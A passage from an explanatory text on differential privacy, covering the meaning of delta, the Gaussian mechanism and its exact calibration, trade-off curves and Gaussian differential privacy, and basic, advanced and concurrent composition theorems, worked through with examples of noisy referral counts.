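For randomised response the formula gives δ(ε) = 3/4 × (1 − e^ε/3). This is 0.5 at an epsilon of 0, 0.34 at 0.5, 0.07 at 1 and zero at ln 3. All four pairs correctly describe the same mechanism. A mechanism's privacy profile is the curve that gives the smallest delta for each epsilon. For the mechanism that publishes a random record, the loss is infinite with probability 1/n and zero otherwise, so the profile stays at 1/n however large epsilon is.

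The formula also gives a safer informal reading of delta. An output with a loss above ε + 1 counts in the formula for at least 63% of its probability, so if a mechanism satisfies (ε, δ), the probability of such a loss is at most δ/0.63, or about 1.6δ. The probability of a loss well above epsilon is at most about delta, but losses slightly above epsilon can be much more common. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* warns that people often misinterpret delta, and proposes a variant of the definition that is easier to interpret.

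### The Gaussian mechanism

The Gaussian mechanism publishes f(x) plus noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose an office uses it to publish the district's referral count, which is 8 if the five-year-old was referred and 7 if not. The privacy loss at a published value t is the log of the ratio of the two normal densities, which equals (t − 7.5)/σ². With Laplace noise the loss stops growing once t is above 8, but with Gaussian noise it keeps growing, so the Gaussian mechanism doesn't satisfy pure differential privacy at any epsilon. Large losses are rare, however. At σ = 2, the loss exceeds 2 only if the published value is above 15.5, which is 3.75 standard deviations above the true count of 8.

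If the statistic changes by Δ between the two datasets, the loss is normally distributed with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and standard deviation Δ/σ.

For a single count, Laplace noise is the better choice. At an epsilon of 2 its standard deviation is 0.7, while the Gaussian mechanism needs σ = 2 for the same epsilon and a delta of about 10^−5. The Gaussian mechanism is better when each person affects many numbers, because its noise depends on the Euclidean sensitivity, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one person can change each of 100 counts by 1, the changes sum to 100, so Laplace noise needs a scale of 50 at an epsilon of 2, which gives a standard deviation of 71. The Euclidean sensitivity is only 10, so Gaussian noise with σ = 20 is enough for the same epsilon and delta.

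How large σ has to be for a given epsilon and delta took researchers some time to settle. Dwork and colleagues showed that for counts and an epsilon of at most 1, a variance of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² is enough. The version that became standard is

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε below 1.

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, found that this formula wastes accuracy for two reasons. Its proof relies on the stricter condition that the loss exceed epsilon with probability at most delta, and then uses an approximation to the tail of the normal distribution where the exact value is available. They replaced both steps and proved that the Gaussian mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

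Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term is the probability that the loss exceeds ε, and the second takes off the part that the factor e^ε already covers. No simple formula gives σ from this condition, but the left-hand side falls as σ grows, so a computer can find the smallest valid σ by repeatedly halving an interval.

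For a count at an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10^−5, the standard formula gives σ = 4.84 and the exact condition gives σ = 3.73. Noise set by the exact condition has 41% less variance for the same guarantee. In Balle and Wang's experiments, the reduction was always at least a third.

The standard formula can also be unsafe outside its range. At an epsilon of 10 and a delta of 10^−5 it gives σ = 0.48, but the exact condition shows that the true delta is 2.3 × 10^−5, more than twice the intended value. Balle and Wang proved that σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε), so noise proportional to 1/ε is too small once epsilon is large enough. As epsilon approaches zero, the formula instead gives too much noise. Its σ grows without limit, although σ = Δ/(2δ) is enough even when epsilon is 0.

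### One mechanism, many pairs

The exact condition gives the whole privacy profile. The table does this for a single count with σ = 2.

| Epsilon | Smallest delta | Probability that the loss exceeds epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.197 | 0.599 |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.227 |
| 1 | 0.0068 | 0.040 |
| 1.5 | 0.00039 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 0.0000094 | 0.000088 |
| 3 | 0.00000000034 | 0.0000000045 |

Every row describes the same noise, so the office could truthfully report an epsilon of 1 with a delta of 0.7%, or an epsilon of 3 with a delta below one in a billion. Epsilon alone therefore means little for a Gaussian mechanism, since the office can make it smaller by accepting a larger delta.

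At an epsilon of 2, the loss exceeds epsilon, though usually by only a little, about nine times as often as the common reading of delta implies (last column). *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* uses that reading as a quick explanation of the definition. For Gaussian noise, taking it literally would make the guarantee look stronger than it is.

### The trade-off curve

An attacker sees a mechanism's output and has to decide which of two neighbouring datasets it came from. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines the mechanism's guarantee by a trade-off curve, which gives the lowest false negative rate that any attack can reach at each false positive rate. A higher curve means better privacy. If the output reveals nothing, the two error rates always add up to at least 1.

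Suppose the neighbour of the five-year-old sees a count with σ = 2 and accepts a false positive rate of 10%. The neighbour guesses "referred" when the published value is above 9.56, which happens 10% of the time if the child was not referred and 21.7% of the time if the child was. The true positive rate is therefore 21.7% and the false negative rate is 78.3%. No other rule has a higher true positive rate at the same false positive rate. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best test ranks outputs by their privacy loss and picks a cut-off, and with Gaussian noise a higher count always means a higher loss.

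An (ε, δ) guarantee limits the true positive rate to e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. For a false positive rate of 10%, the rows of the profile table give these limits:

| Epsilon | Limit on the true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7% |
| 0.5 | 21.7% |
| 1 | 27.9% |
| 1.5 | 44.9% |
| 2 | 73.9% |

All the limits hold at once, so the lowest one is the tightest, and it matches the neighbour's actual rate to the first decimal place. At another false positive rate, a different epsilon would give the lowest limit. Dong and colleagues proved that the full privacy profile and the trade-off curve can always be calculated from each other. But a data holder who publishes only the row for an epsilon of 2 gives readers a limit of 73.9%, more than three times the true rate.

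When epsilon is large, e^ε times the false positive rate can exceed 100%, so it no longer limits the share of members an attack can detect. Swapping the two datasets in the definition shows that the false negative rate is still at least e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − false positive rate). With an epsilon of 8 and a false positive rate of 10%, this minimum is 0.03%, so the guarantee allows an attack that detects 99.97% of members.

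Trade-off curves also give a sound way to rank mechanisms, which Dong and colleagues base on a theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1950. If the first mechanism's curve is at or above the second's everywhere, the first is at least as private. For the pairs of datasets the curves describe, someone could produce the first mechanism's output by processing the second's. If the curves cross, neither mechanism is more private against every attacker.

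### Gaussian differential privacy

A whole curve is awkward to report. Dong and colleagues proposed a family of curves with a single parameter, mu (μ). Imagine that someone draws one number either from a normal distribution with mean 0 or from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1, and you have to say which. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if attacking it is at least as hard as this, meaning that at every false positive rate α the false negative rate is at least

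Φ(Φ^(−1)(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ^(−1) is the inverse of Φ. The Gaussian mechanism with σ = Δ/μ satisfies this definition, and its curve is exactly this one. The count with σ = 2 thus has a μ of 0.5, and that number is enough to recover every row of its profile.

In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) calculated the highest true positive rates that different values of μ allow.

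| Mu | False positive rate 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 15.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.9% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 37.2% | 76.4% |

A bound on μ also limits attacks other than membership inference. If an attacker has a 10% chance of guessing a person's sensitive attribute before seeing the output, that chance rises to at most 38.9% afterwards for a μ of 1. Dong and colleagues regard a μ of 0.5 as reasonably private and a μ of 1 as borderline. At a μ of 3, which they consider basically non-private, an attacker can hold both error rates to 7%.

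For a group of k people, μ grows to at most kμ. If μ is 0.5 for one person, it can be as high as 2 for a family of four, which raises the limit on the true positive rate from 21.7% to 76.4% at a false positive rate of 10%. The μ values of repeated releases combine by a simple rule.

### The case against reporting one pair

Most papers on private machine learning report an epsilon at one fixed delta. Gomez and colleagues argue that they should report μ instead, wherever it fits. One of their reasons is that epsilons at different deltas are not comparable, although researchers usually choose delta according to the size of the dataset. They converted common pairs into the μ of the Gaussian mechanism that just satisfies them:

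| Epsilon | Mu at delta 10^−5 | Mu at delta 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 1.26 |

A Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10^−5 has a μ of 1.31, so it is less private than one with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10^−9, which has a μ of 1.26. Kulynych's guest post on Ted's blog, *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, opens with this example. The difference in protection is small. At a false positive rate of 10%, an attack has a true positive rate of at most about 51% against the first mechanism and 49% against the second. But someone who compared only the epsilons would pick the less private mechanism. Calculating both epsilons at the same delta would also prevent this mistake, because the second mechanism has an epsilon of about 5.7 at a delta of 10^−5.

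Their other objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a single delta. Gomez and colleagues took an image classifier that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, a training method that adds Gaussian noise at every step. Its published guarantee is an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10^−5. The exact trade-off curve limits an attacker to a true positive rate of 61% at a false positive rate of 10%. From a single pair, they calculate, a reader could conclude only that the rate is at most 99.95%. (The reported epsilon of 8 gives 99.97%. Their figure fits an epsilon of about 7.45, which matches the μ they calculate for this model.)

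The single pair of epsilon and delta gives such a weak limit because the limit has to hold for every mechanism that satisfies the pair. One of these is randomised response with an epsilon of 8, in which people tell the truth 99.97% of the time, so the interviewer learns almost everything. A reader who sees only the pair can't tell whether the data holder used something like randomised response or a method that adds Gaussian noise thousands of times.

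Gomez and colleagues use regret, a quantity Georgios Kaissis and colleagues introduced to compare mechanisms, to measure how much a summary loses. Suppose an attacker has to say whether an image was in the training data, starting from even odds. Under the exact curve for this classifier, even the best attack is wrong about 21.6% of the time. Under the single pair, the error could be as low as 0.03% to 0.06%. Regret is the largest such gap over all possible starting odds. It is 21.7% for the single pair, almost all of which already appears at even odds, and 0.1% for a μ of 1.57.

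Their paper gives μ for this model as 1.57 in the text but 1.3 in a table of the same results. The 61% limit on the true positive rate corresponds to μ = 1.57, and μ = 1.3 would lower it to about 51%.

Gomez and colleagues propose computing the exact curve with an accountant, a program that adds up the privacy loss of many steps, and then reporting the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies at or below the exact one at every false positive rate. This μ never overstates the protection. If the regret is below 1%, μ overstates the largest possible gap between an attack's true and false positive rates by at most 2 percentage points, and they treat it as a practically complete description. They found that DP-SGD generally meets this standard with at least 400 steps and a noise level at least twice the limit on each example's influence. By the same measure, μ describes their image classifier far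 better than epsilon describes the Laplace mechanism, where the regret is 3.4%.

The proposed method starts from a numerical bound for the actual number of steps, so it avoids the problem some researchers see in Gaussian differential privacy, which they believe is only an approximation for very many steps. Earlier work did use approximations that made training look more private than it was. Others object that reporting μ with its regret means reporting two numbers again. The reply is that μ is a valid bound whatever the regret is, while an epsilon can't be interpreted without its delta.

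In this reply, Gomez and colleagues are correct about validity, but they go too far in concluding that μ values are directly comparable across all mechanisms. Comparing two bounds shows which mechanism is more private only if both bounds are close to the truth. Randomised response with a 3/4 chance of a true answer has a μ of 1.35, slightly worse than the 1.3 of a certain Gaussian mechanism. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, however, an attack can detect at most 0.3% of members under randomised response and 3.7% under the Gaussian mechanism. Randomised response is therefore much safer for someone who fears a confident accusation, despite its higher μ.

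### Where a single mu does not fit

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that μ describes randomised response badly. In their example the regret is 5.8%. The Gaussian curve matches the exact one where the two error rates are equal, but it is far too pessimistic at low false positive rates. The same problem arises whenever the data holder knows only a mechanism's pure epsilon, because randomised response is the worst case for that epsilon.

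A single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero doesn't guarantee that a mechanism has a finite μ. If a mechanism publishes one of n records at random, an attacker who accuses Alice only when her record appears has no false positives, but still detects her with probability 1/n. Under Gaussian differential privacy, an attack with no false positives can't detect anyone, however large μ is. The colour survey has no finite μ for the same reason, since an ultramarine row proves that the woman took part.

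For some mechanisms, nobody knows the trade-off curve. Kulynych notes that no general description of the curve exists yet for Report-Noisy-Max, which adds noise to the scores of several candidates and publishes only the winner's name. Report-Noisy-Max is a component of PATE, a method for training a model on the noisy votes of other models. The curve is also unknown for some methods that adapt the amount of noise to the data, for which researchers have proved only pure or approximate guarantees. In such cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the privacy profile if it can be computed, alongside the usual epsilon at a fixed delta.

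## How privacy loss adds up over repeated queries

An office answers questions about the district's referrals with Laplace noise, at an epsilon of 0.1 per answer. The true count for ages 0 to 5 is 8 if the five-year-old was referred and 7 if not. The noise has a scale of 10, so a neighbour who guesses "referred" whenever the answer is above 7.5 is wrong 47.6% of the time, barely better than chance. But the neighbour can repeat the question, and the office draws fresh noise each time. Averaging 100 answers reduces the standard deviation from 14 to 1.4, and a guess based on the average is wrong about 36% of the time. With 10,000 answers, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the guess is wrong about once in 5,000 times.

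Using another kind of noise would not prevent this. If an answer contains any information about the child, its distribution depends on whether the child was referred, and with enough independent samples anyone can tell two different distributions apart. So no useful mechanism can keep the same epsilon however often people use it. At best, a data holder can have a rule for calculating the total loss from the losses of the parts. Using several mechanisms on the same data is called composition, and such a rule is called a composition theorem.

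### Adding the epsilons

In basic composition, the epsilons add. If one mechanism is ε₁-differentially private and a second is ε₂-differentially private, publishing both outputs is (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. The two mechanisms draw their noise independently, so the probability of any pair of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. Moving to a neighbouring dataset changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so the product changes by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The same argument extends to any number of mechanisms. For 100 counts at an epsilon of 0.1 each, the total is 10.

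The analyst may choose the second question after seeing the first answer. The probability of the pair is then the probability of y₁ times the probability of y₂ given y₁. This conditional probability still changes by at most a factor of e^ε₂, as long as the second mechanism satisfies its guarantee for every possible y₁.

The deltas add too, though the proof needs one more step. Let S be a set of pairs of answers. For each first answer y₁, let q(y₁) be the probability, on the neighbouring dataset x′, that the pair (y₁, y₂) is in S, where y₂ is the second answer. On x, the corresponding probability is at most e^ε₂ × q(y₁) + δ₂. It is also at most 1, so it can't exceed h(y₁) + δ₂, where h(y₁) is the smaller of e^ε₂ × q(y₁) and 1.

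Now average over the first answer. The definition limits the probabilities of sets, but the same limit holds for the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, because such an average is a mixture of probabilities of sets. The average of h on x is therefore at most e^ε₁ times its average on x′, plus δ₁. On x′, the average of h is at most e^ε₂ times the average of q, which is the probability of S. Putting these together,

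Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε₁ + ε₂) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ₁ + δ₂,

where M publishes both answers. If the office adds Gaussian noise to 100 counts and each satisfies an epsilon of 0.1 with a delta of 10^−8, the total is an epsilon of 10 with a delta of 10^−6.

Basic composition also bounds the privacy loss from the two tables that revealed the five-year-old's referral by subtraction. If the office publishes each referral count at an epsilon of 0.5, the pair has an epsilon of 1, which limits the loss for every child in the district. The five-year-old's loss is at most 0.5, because only one of the counts includes that child. The neighbour can still subtract one count from the other, but the difference contains the noise from both.

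A data holder can also start with a privacy budget, the total loss it will allow, and divide it among the questions. With a budget of 1, an office could assign 0.5 to its most important count and 0.01 to each of 50 others. The average error would be 2 for the important count and 100 for each of the others. Steinke points out that the theorem doesn't determine how to divide the budget, which depends on which results matter most.

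### What the sum assumes

The proof multiplies probabilities, so each mechanism must draw its noise independently. Suppose the office draws one random number and adds it to both referral counts. Each count on its own has the same guarantee as before. But the noise cancels when the neighbour subtracts one published count from the other, and the difference of exactly 1 reveals the referral with certainty. The office can safely store a noisy answer and return it whenever someone repeats the question, because the later copies are computed from the first answer alone.

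In his doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Damien Desfontaines gives an example where the only randomness is the attacker's ignorance of the data. Someone publishes the exact number of yes votes, and also the exact number excluding one particular voter's. If the attacker doesn't know how the others voted, each total on its own can hide that person's vote, and each satisfies a definition of privacy that counts this ignorance as protection. But subtracting one total from the other reveals the vote. Once the attacker has seen the first total, only two values are possible for the second, so the ignorance that protected the first release no longer protects the second. If a mechanism instead adds fresh noise to each total, seeing the first doesn't reduce the noise in the second.

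The mechanisms can use different datasets, and their owners need not know of each other. If a hospital, an insurer and a tax office all hold Bob's records and each publishes at an epsilon of 0.1, his total loss is at most 0.3. For this bound to hold, the epsilons must be fixed in advance, even if the questions are not, as Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*. Analysts who choose each epsilon based on earlier answers need a separate theorem.

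### Counts of separate groups

When each person can affect only one of the results, the total epsilon is the largest of the individual epsilons, not their sum. This is called parallel composition. Suppose the country has 100 districts and the office publishes one count for each, at an epsilon of 0.1. Adding or removing a person changes the data of only one district. In the ratio of probabilities, the factors for the other 99 districts cancel because they are the same on both datasets, and the remaining factor is at most e^0.1. The total epsilon is therefore 0.1. It would be 10 if the same person could be included in all 100 counts. As with the table by age band, replacing a record can affect two groups, so under that definition of neighbours the total for the districts is 0.2.

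Most releases combine sequential and parallel composition. Suppose an office publishes 100 counts, each with a privacy loss of 0.1, in four tables of 25 cells: one by district, one by age band, one by occupation and one by type of housing. Each person falls in one cell of each table, so the cells within a table compose in parallel and the table's privacy loss is 0.1. The four tables compose sequentially, so their losses add up to 0.4.

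The rule that assigns each person to a group must depend only on that person's own record. If the office instead splits the population at its median age, one extra person can move the median and push somebody else into the other group, so both groups change in ways the argument doesn't cover. Losses also add up when the same person appears in more than one group. If hospitals publish separately with a privacy loss of 0.1 each, a patient who has attended three of them has a total loss of 0.3.

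### A smaller total at the price of a small delta

Suppose 100 overlapping counts, such as the numbers of residents with each of 100 medical conditions, are published at an epsilon of 0.1 each. Steinke shows why the total epsilon cannot be lower than 10 under pure differential privacy. If one person has all 100 conditions, leaving them out lowers every true count by 1. When all 100 noise values are positive, each published count is e^0.1 (about 1.11) times as likely with the person in the data as without, so the whole release is e^10 times as likely.

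But all 100 values are positive with a probability of 2^−100, which is less than one in 10^30. Pure differential privacy has to cover this case, while a small delta lets the data holder ignore it. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, used this to prove what is now the advanced composition theorem. If k mechanisms each satisfy (ε, δ), then for any δ′ above zero, their composition satisfies an epsilon of

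ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) × ε + k × ε(e^ε − 1)

with a total delta of kδ + δ′. Laplace noise has a δ of zero, so for the 100 counts the total delta is just δ′. With δ′ set to 10^−6, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05, so the total epsilon is about 6.3 instead of 10.

The advanced composition theorem covers an attacker who, in each round, picks two neighbouring datasets and a mechanism, then sees the mechanism's output on one of the two. A secret choice at the start determines whether it is always the first dataset or always the second. For example, the attacker might always pick a first dataset with Bob's real record and a second with junk in its place, using a different organisation's data each time. The theorem then limits how well anyone can tell whether Bob's data were ever used. If 1,000 organisations hold his data over his lifetime and he wants a total epsilon of 1, basic composition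 requires each of them to keep its epsilon to 0.001. Advanced composition allows each 0.0058, but adds a delta of 10^−6.

### Where the formula comes from

The privacy loss of a whole release is the sum of the losses of its parts, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Basic composition adds up the largest possible loss from each part. Advanced composition bounds how large the sum is likely to be.

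For the person with all 100 conditions, each count has a privacy loss of exactly 0.1 if its noise is positive, which happens half the time, and exactly −0.1 if the noise is below −1, which happens 45.2% of the time. Otherwise, the loss lies in between. The average is only 0.0048, about a twentieth of the maximum, because answers that are evidence for the wrong dataset are almost as common as answers that are evidence for the right one.

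The average is this small for every mechanism with pure differential privacy. Let p and p′ be the probabilities of an output under x and x′. The average loss when x is the true dataset is the sum of p × ln(p/p′) over all outputs, and the average when x′ is the true one is the sum of p′ × ln(p′/p). Neither average can be negative, so each is at most their total, which is the sum of

(p − p′) × ln(p/p′).

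The logarithm is at most ε in size. The larger of p and p′ is at most e^ε times the smaller, so they differ by at most e^ε − 1 times the smaller. Over all outputs, the smaller probabilities add up to at most 1. The average loss is therefore at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is 0.0105 when ε is 0.1. For small ε, e^ε − 1 is close to ε, so the average loss is at most about ε². Multiplying the bound ε(e^ε − 1) by k gives the second term of the formula.

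This argument limits two averages when only one is needed, so its bound on the average loss is about twice as large as necessary. Steinke proves that the average loss is at most ε²/2, or 0.005 here, which is very near the true value for Laplace noise. This reduces the second term from 1.05 to 0.5 and the total for 100 counts from 6.3 to about 5.8. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) gives the exact optimum, which is lower still.

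The losses also vary around their average, and this variation produces the first term. Each loss lies between −ε and ε, so its variance is at most ε². If the losses are independent, their variances add up to at most kε². The standard deviation of the sum is therefore at most ε√k, which explains the square root in the formula. For 100 counts this bound is 1. Positive and negative losses partly cancel, so the sum usually stays within a few units of its average, even though it could reach 10.

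Losses aren't independent if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. An analyst might even change tactics after a lucky answer. But whatever has happened so far, the next loss is still between −ε and ε and its average is still at most ε(e^ε − 1). Azuma's inequality, a tail bound for sums whose terms may depend on earlier ones, needs only these two facts. It limits the probability that the sum exceeds

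k × ε(e^ε − 1) + z × √k × ε

to at most e^(−z²/2), for any positive z. Setting this probability equal to δ′ gives z = √(2 ln(1/δ′)), which is 5.26 for a δ′ of 10^−6, and substituting it gives the formula. The last step is the fact that a mechanism whose loss exceeds ε′ with probability at most δ′ satisfies (ε′, δ′).

### Where delta goes

The two parts of the total delta, kδ and δ′, cover different events. The δ′ term covers runs in which the noise points the same way far more often than expected. In the example of 100 Laplace counts, even the worst of these runs has a loss of at most 10, because each count adds at most 0.1. The release therefore satisfies an epsilon of 10 with a delta of 0. It also satisfies an epsilon of 6.3 with a delta of 10^−6.

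The kδ term comes from the mechanisms themselves and can be more serious. Dwork and colleagues handle it by showing that an output distribution satisfying (ε, δ) is within δ of one that satisfies the limit on epsilon alone. Over k steps these differences add up to at most kδ, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. If 100 counts each have Gaussian noise that gives an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of 10^−8, together they satisfy an epsilon of 6.3 and a delta of 2 × 10^−6, with half of that delta coming from the counts and half from δ′. A mechanism that publishes everything with probability δ would do so in at least one of k runs with a probability of almost kδ, so a data holder who plans many releases has to make each delta correspondingly smaller.

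The total epsilon grows slowly as δ′ shrinks, because δ′ enters the formula through the square root of a logarithm. For the 100 counts, reducing δ′ from 10^−6 to 10^−9 raises the total epsilon from 6.3 to 7.5.

### When the advanced bound is worse

The table compares the two theorems for counts with an epsilon of 0.1 each and a δ′ of 10^−6. The middle columns show the two terms of the 2010 formula.

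| Number of counts | Basic total | Term from the average loss | Term from the variation | Advanced total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1.66 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.05 | 5.26 | 6.31 |
| 400 | 40 | 4.21 | 10.51 | 14.72 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.52 | 16.62 | 27.14 |

For 10 counts, the advanced bound is worse, at about 1.8 against 1.0. The tail bound allows for a sum 5.26 standard deviations from its average, but with so few counts the sum can't get that far, because it can never exceed 1. The advanced bound is better from 35 counts onwards. Both theorems hold at once, so an office can always report the smaller total, which is how Steinke states the theorem.

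The advanced bound is also worse than the basic total when epsilons are large. If each mechanism has an epsilon above ln 2, or about 0.69, then e^ε − 1 is above 1 and the second term alone exceeds the basic total, however many mechanisms there are. Steinke's version does better, but when each epsilon is 1, it beats the basic total only with 111 or more mechanisms.

The square-root growth eventually ends because the term from the average loss grows in proportion to the number of counts. In the 2010 formula, that term overtakes the square-root term at about 2,500 counts. By then the total epsilon is over 50, far too large for a meaningful guarantee.

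When the mechanisms have different epsilons, basic composition depends on their sum and advanced composition mostly on the sum of their squares. If one release at an epsilon of 1 is added to the 100 counts at 0.1, it contributes a tenth as much to the sum as the counts do together, but just as much to the sum of squares, since 1² equals 100 × 0.1². Steinke's formula gives a total epsilon of about 8.4 for all 101 releases, up from 5.8 for the counts alone. An analyst who relies on advanced composition therefore has a reason to avoid mixing a few high-epsilon queries with many low-epsilon ones.

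### What the square root buys

Suppose the office has a total privacy budget of epsilon = 1 and, for the advanced theorem, delta = 10^−6. If the office adds Laplace noise to each count, its average error depends on which theorem the office uses to divide the budget.

| Number of counts | Average error with basic composition | Average error with advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 54 |
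| 10,000 | 10,000 | 544 |

If the district has 10,000 residents, an average error of 10,000 makes the counts useless, but with an average error of 544 the larger counts are still informative. In *Differential privacy*, Dwork surveys ways to get more utility from a given guarantee and attributes much of the utility lost when composing many queries to loose upper bounds on the privacy loss.

The reconstruction attacks show that this approach can't reduce the error much further. Dinur and Nissim's attack works when the errors are well below the square root of the population n, which is 100 here. An error of 544 is only about five times that, so the error's growth with the square root of the number of counts reflects a real limit, not just a weakness of the proof.

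The limit applies to errors on large numbers of random counts, but an office can answer more questions than independent noise would allow. With independent noise, the errors reach the size of the population once the number of counts approaches n². Dwork and colleagues cite a 2008 result of Blum, Ligett and Roth that can answer more by releasing a synthetic database, made-up records whose counts approximate the real ones. All the answers then come from one object, so their errors are related, and the office doesn't incur a separate privacy loss for each question. The method of Dwork and colleagues also builds one summary for a large set of questions, but it accesses the data in many rounds, so they needed the advanced theorem.

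The total of 6.3 still overstates the privacy loss from the 100 counts. If all 100 answer the neighbour's one question about the five-year-old, a neighbour who starts from even odds and averages them will guess right about 64% of the time. An epsilon of 10 would allow a success rate of 99.995%, and an epsilon of 6.3 with a delta of 10^−6 would allow 99.8%. Averaging isn't quite the best attack, but a better one closes little of this gap. Most of the gap arises because the theorem uses only the mechanisms' epsilons, and because any single pair of epsilon and delta is a loose summary of the privacy loss.

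### Several analyses running at once

Many systems answer a series of questions, and their later answers may depend on earlier questions. Both theorems extend easily to such interactive mechanisms if the analyst finishes with one before starting the next. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021) studies an analyst who switches back and forth, for example between the query systems of two health agencies that share some patients. The systems draw independent noise, but the analyst can base each question to one on the latest answer from the other. This kind of switching can cause privacy failures in cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but standard ones can reveal more when a prover runs several at once.

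For pure differential privacy, Vadhan and Wang proved that an analyst gains nothing by switching between systems. They showed that, for any two neighbouring datasets, a single randomised response can be used to simulate an interactive mechanism with the same epsilon, whatever the analyst asks. Everything the analyst sees from 100 interleaved systems can therefore be computed from 100 independent randomised responses, so the totals of 10 and 6.3 still hold. For mechanisms with a delta above zero, their bound on the total delta was much weaker. For 100 systems with an epsilon of 0.1 each, it was about 209,000 times the delta of one system, instead of 100 times, and they left open whether this was necessary.

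Xin Lyu's *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022) closed the gap for systems that do not communicate with one another. Regehr and colleagues report that concurrent composition is now known to add no extra privacy loss under any of the common forms of differential privacy. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) extends the results to mechanisms that keep publishing while new data arrive. Under pure differential privacy, the extended results also cover parallel composition, with no limit on how many such mechanisms the analyst may start.

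## The best bound when only epsilon and delta are known

For 100 counts with an epsilon of 0.1 each, the advanced composition theorem gives a total epsilon of 6.3 at a delta of 10^−6, and Steinke's sharper version gives 5.8. The lowest correct total depends on what the person calculating it knows.

A bound is tight if some case reaches it, but people use the word for the answers to two different questions. If an auditor knows only that each of the 100 mechanisms satisfies an epsilon of 0.1, the best total is the smallest one that is correct for every set of 100 mechanisms with that guarantee. An auditor who also knows what the mechanisms do can ask for the true total of those particular mechanisms, which may be much lower. For example, if all 100 mechanisms ignore the data and publish coin tosses, each satisfies an epsilon of 0.1, but their true total is zero.

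Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, define the optimal composition bound as the largest total privacy loss that mechanisms with the given epsilons and deltas can have. The true loss of a real system can be far below this bound, and Steinke notes that extra information about the mechanisms leads to better bounds. With epsilon and delta alone, the optimal bound is the best possible.

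### The worst mechanism

Kairouz and colleagues found that randomised response is the worst mechanism for any given epsilon, in the sense that it reveals at least as much as any other mechanism with the same epsilon. If the real dataset is one of two neighbouring datasets, someone who sees only a randomised answer to the question "is it the first dataset?" can produce an output with exactly the distribution that the other mechanism would have had on the real data.

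Murtagh and Vadhan give an explicit recipe for this simulation. Let p(y) and p′(y) be the probabilities of an output y under the first and second dataset. After a yes, publish y with probability

(e^ε × p(y) − p′(y)) / (e^ε − 1),

and after a no, use the same formula with p and p′ swapped. The definition of differential privacy ensures that these numbers are never negative, and they add up to 1.

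Suppose an office publishes a random rating of the referrals in the district, with probabilities that depend on whether the five-year-old was referred.

| Rating | Probability if referred | Probability if not | Recipe after a yes | Recipe after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Low | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 |

The rating has an epsilon of ln 3, so the matching randomised response gives the true answer with probability 3/4. If the child was referred, the recipe gives "high" with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 and "low" with probability 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, the same probabilities the office uses. Nobody can recover the randomised answer from the rating, because "medium" is equally likely under either dataset.

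When δ is above zero, the worst mechanism publishes the true answer with probability δ, marking it as certain, and otherwise gives an ordinary randomised response.

The composition theorem follows. Anyone can compute the outputs of 100 mechanisms from 100 randomised answers, and later processing can't weaken a guarantee, so no 100 mechanisms with the same epsilon and delta have a larger total privacy loss than 100 randomised responses. This is also true if the analyst chooses each mechanism after seeing earlier outputs, because the recipe for each step can depend on those outputs. Randomised response has the same epsilon and delta as the mechanisms, so no smaller total would be correct for every case.

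Some ordinary mechanisms reach this worst case. Geometric noise is the whole-number version of Laplace noise, and adds m to a count with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|m|). If the true count is 8 with the child's referral and 7 without it, every published value of 8 or more is e^ε times as likely if the child was referred, and every value of 7 or less is e^ε times as likely if not. The neighbour therefore learns about the referral only from which side of 7.5 the value falls on, which is equivalent to a randomised response. Kairouz and colleagues proved that geometric noise on counts reaches the optimal bound for every pair of neighbouring datasets, with k as the number of counts that differ between them. With Laplace noise, a value between 7 and 8 is weaker evidence, so the true total privacy loss is slightly lower.

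### The exact total

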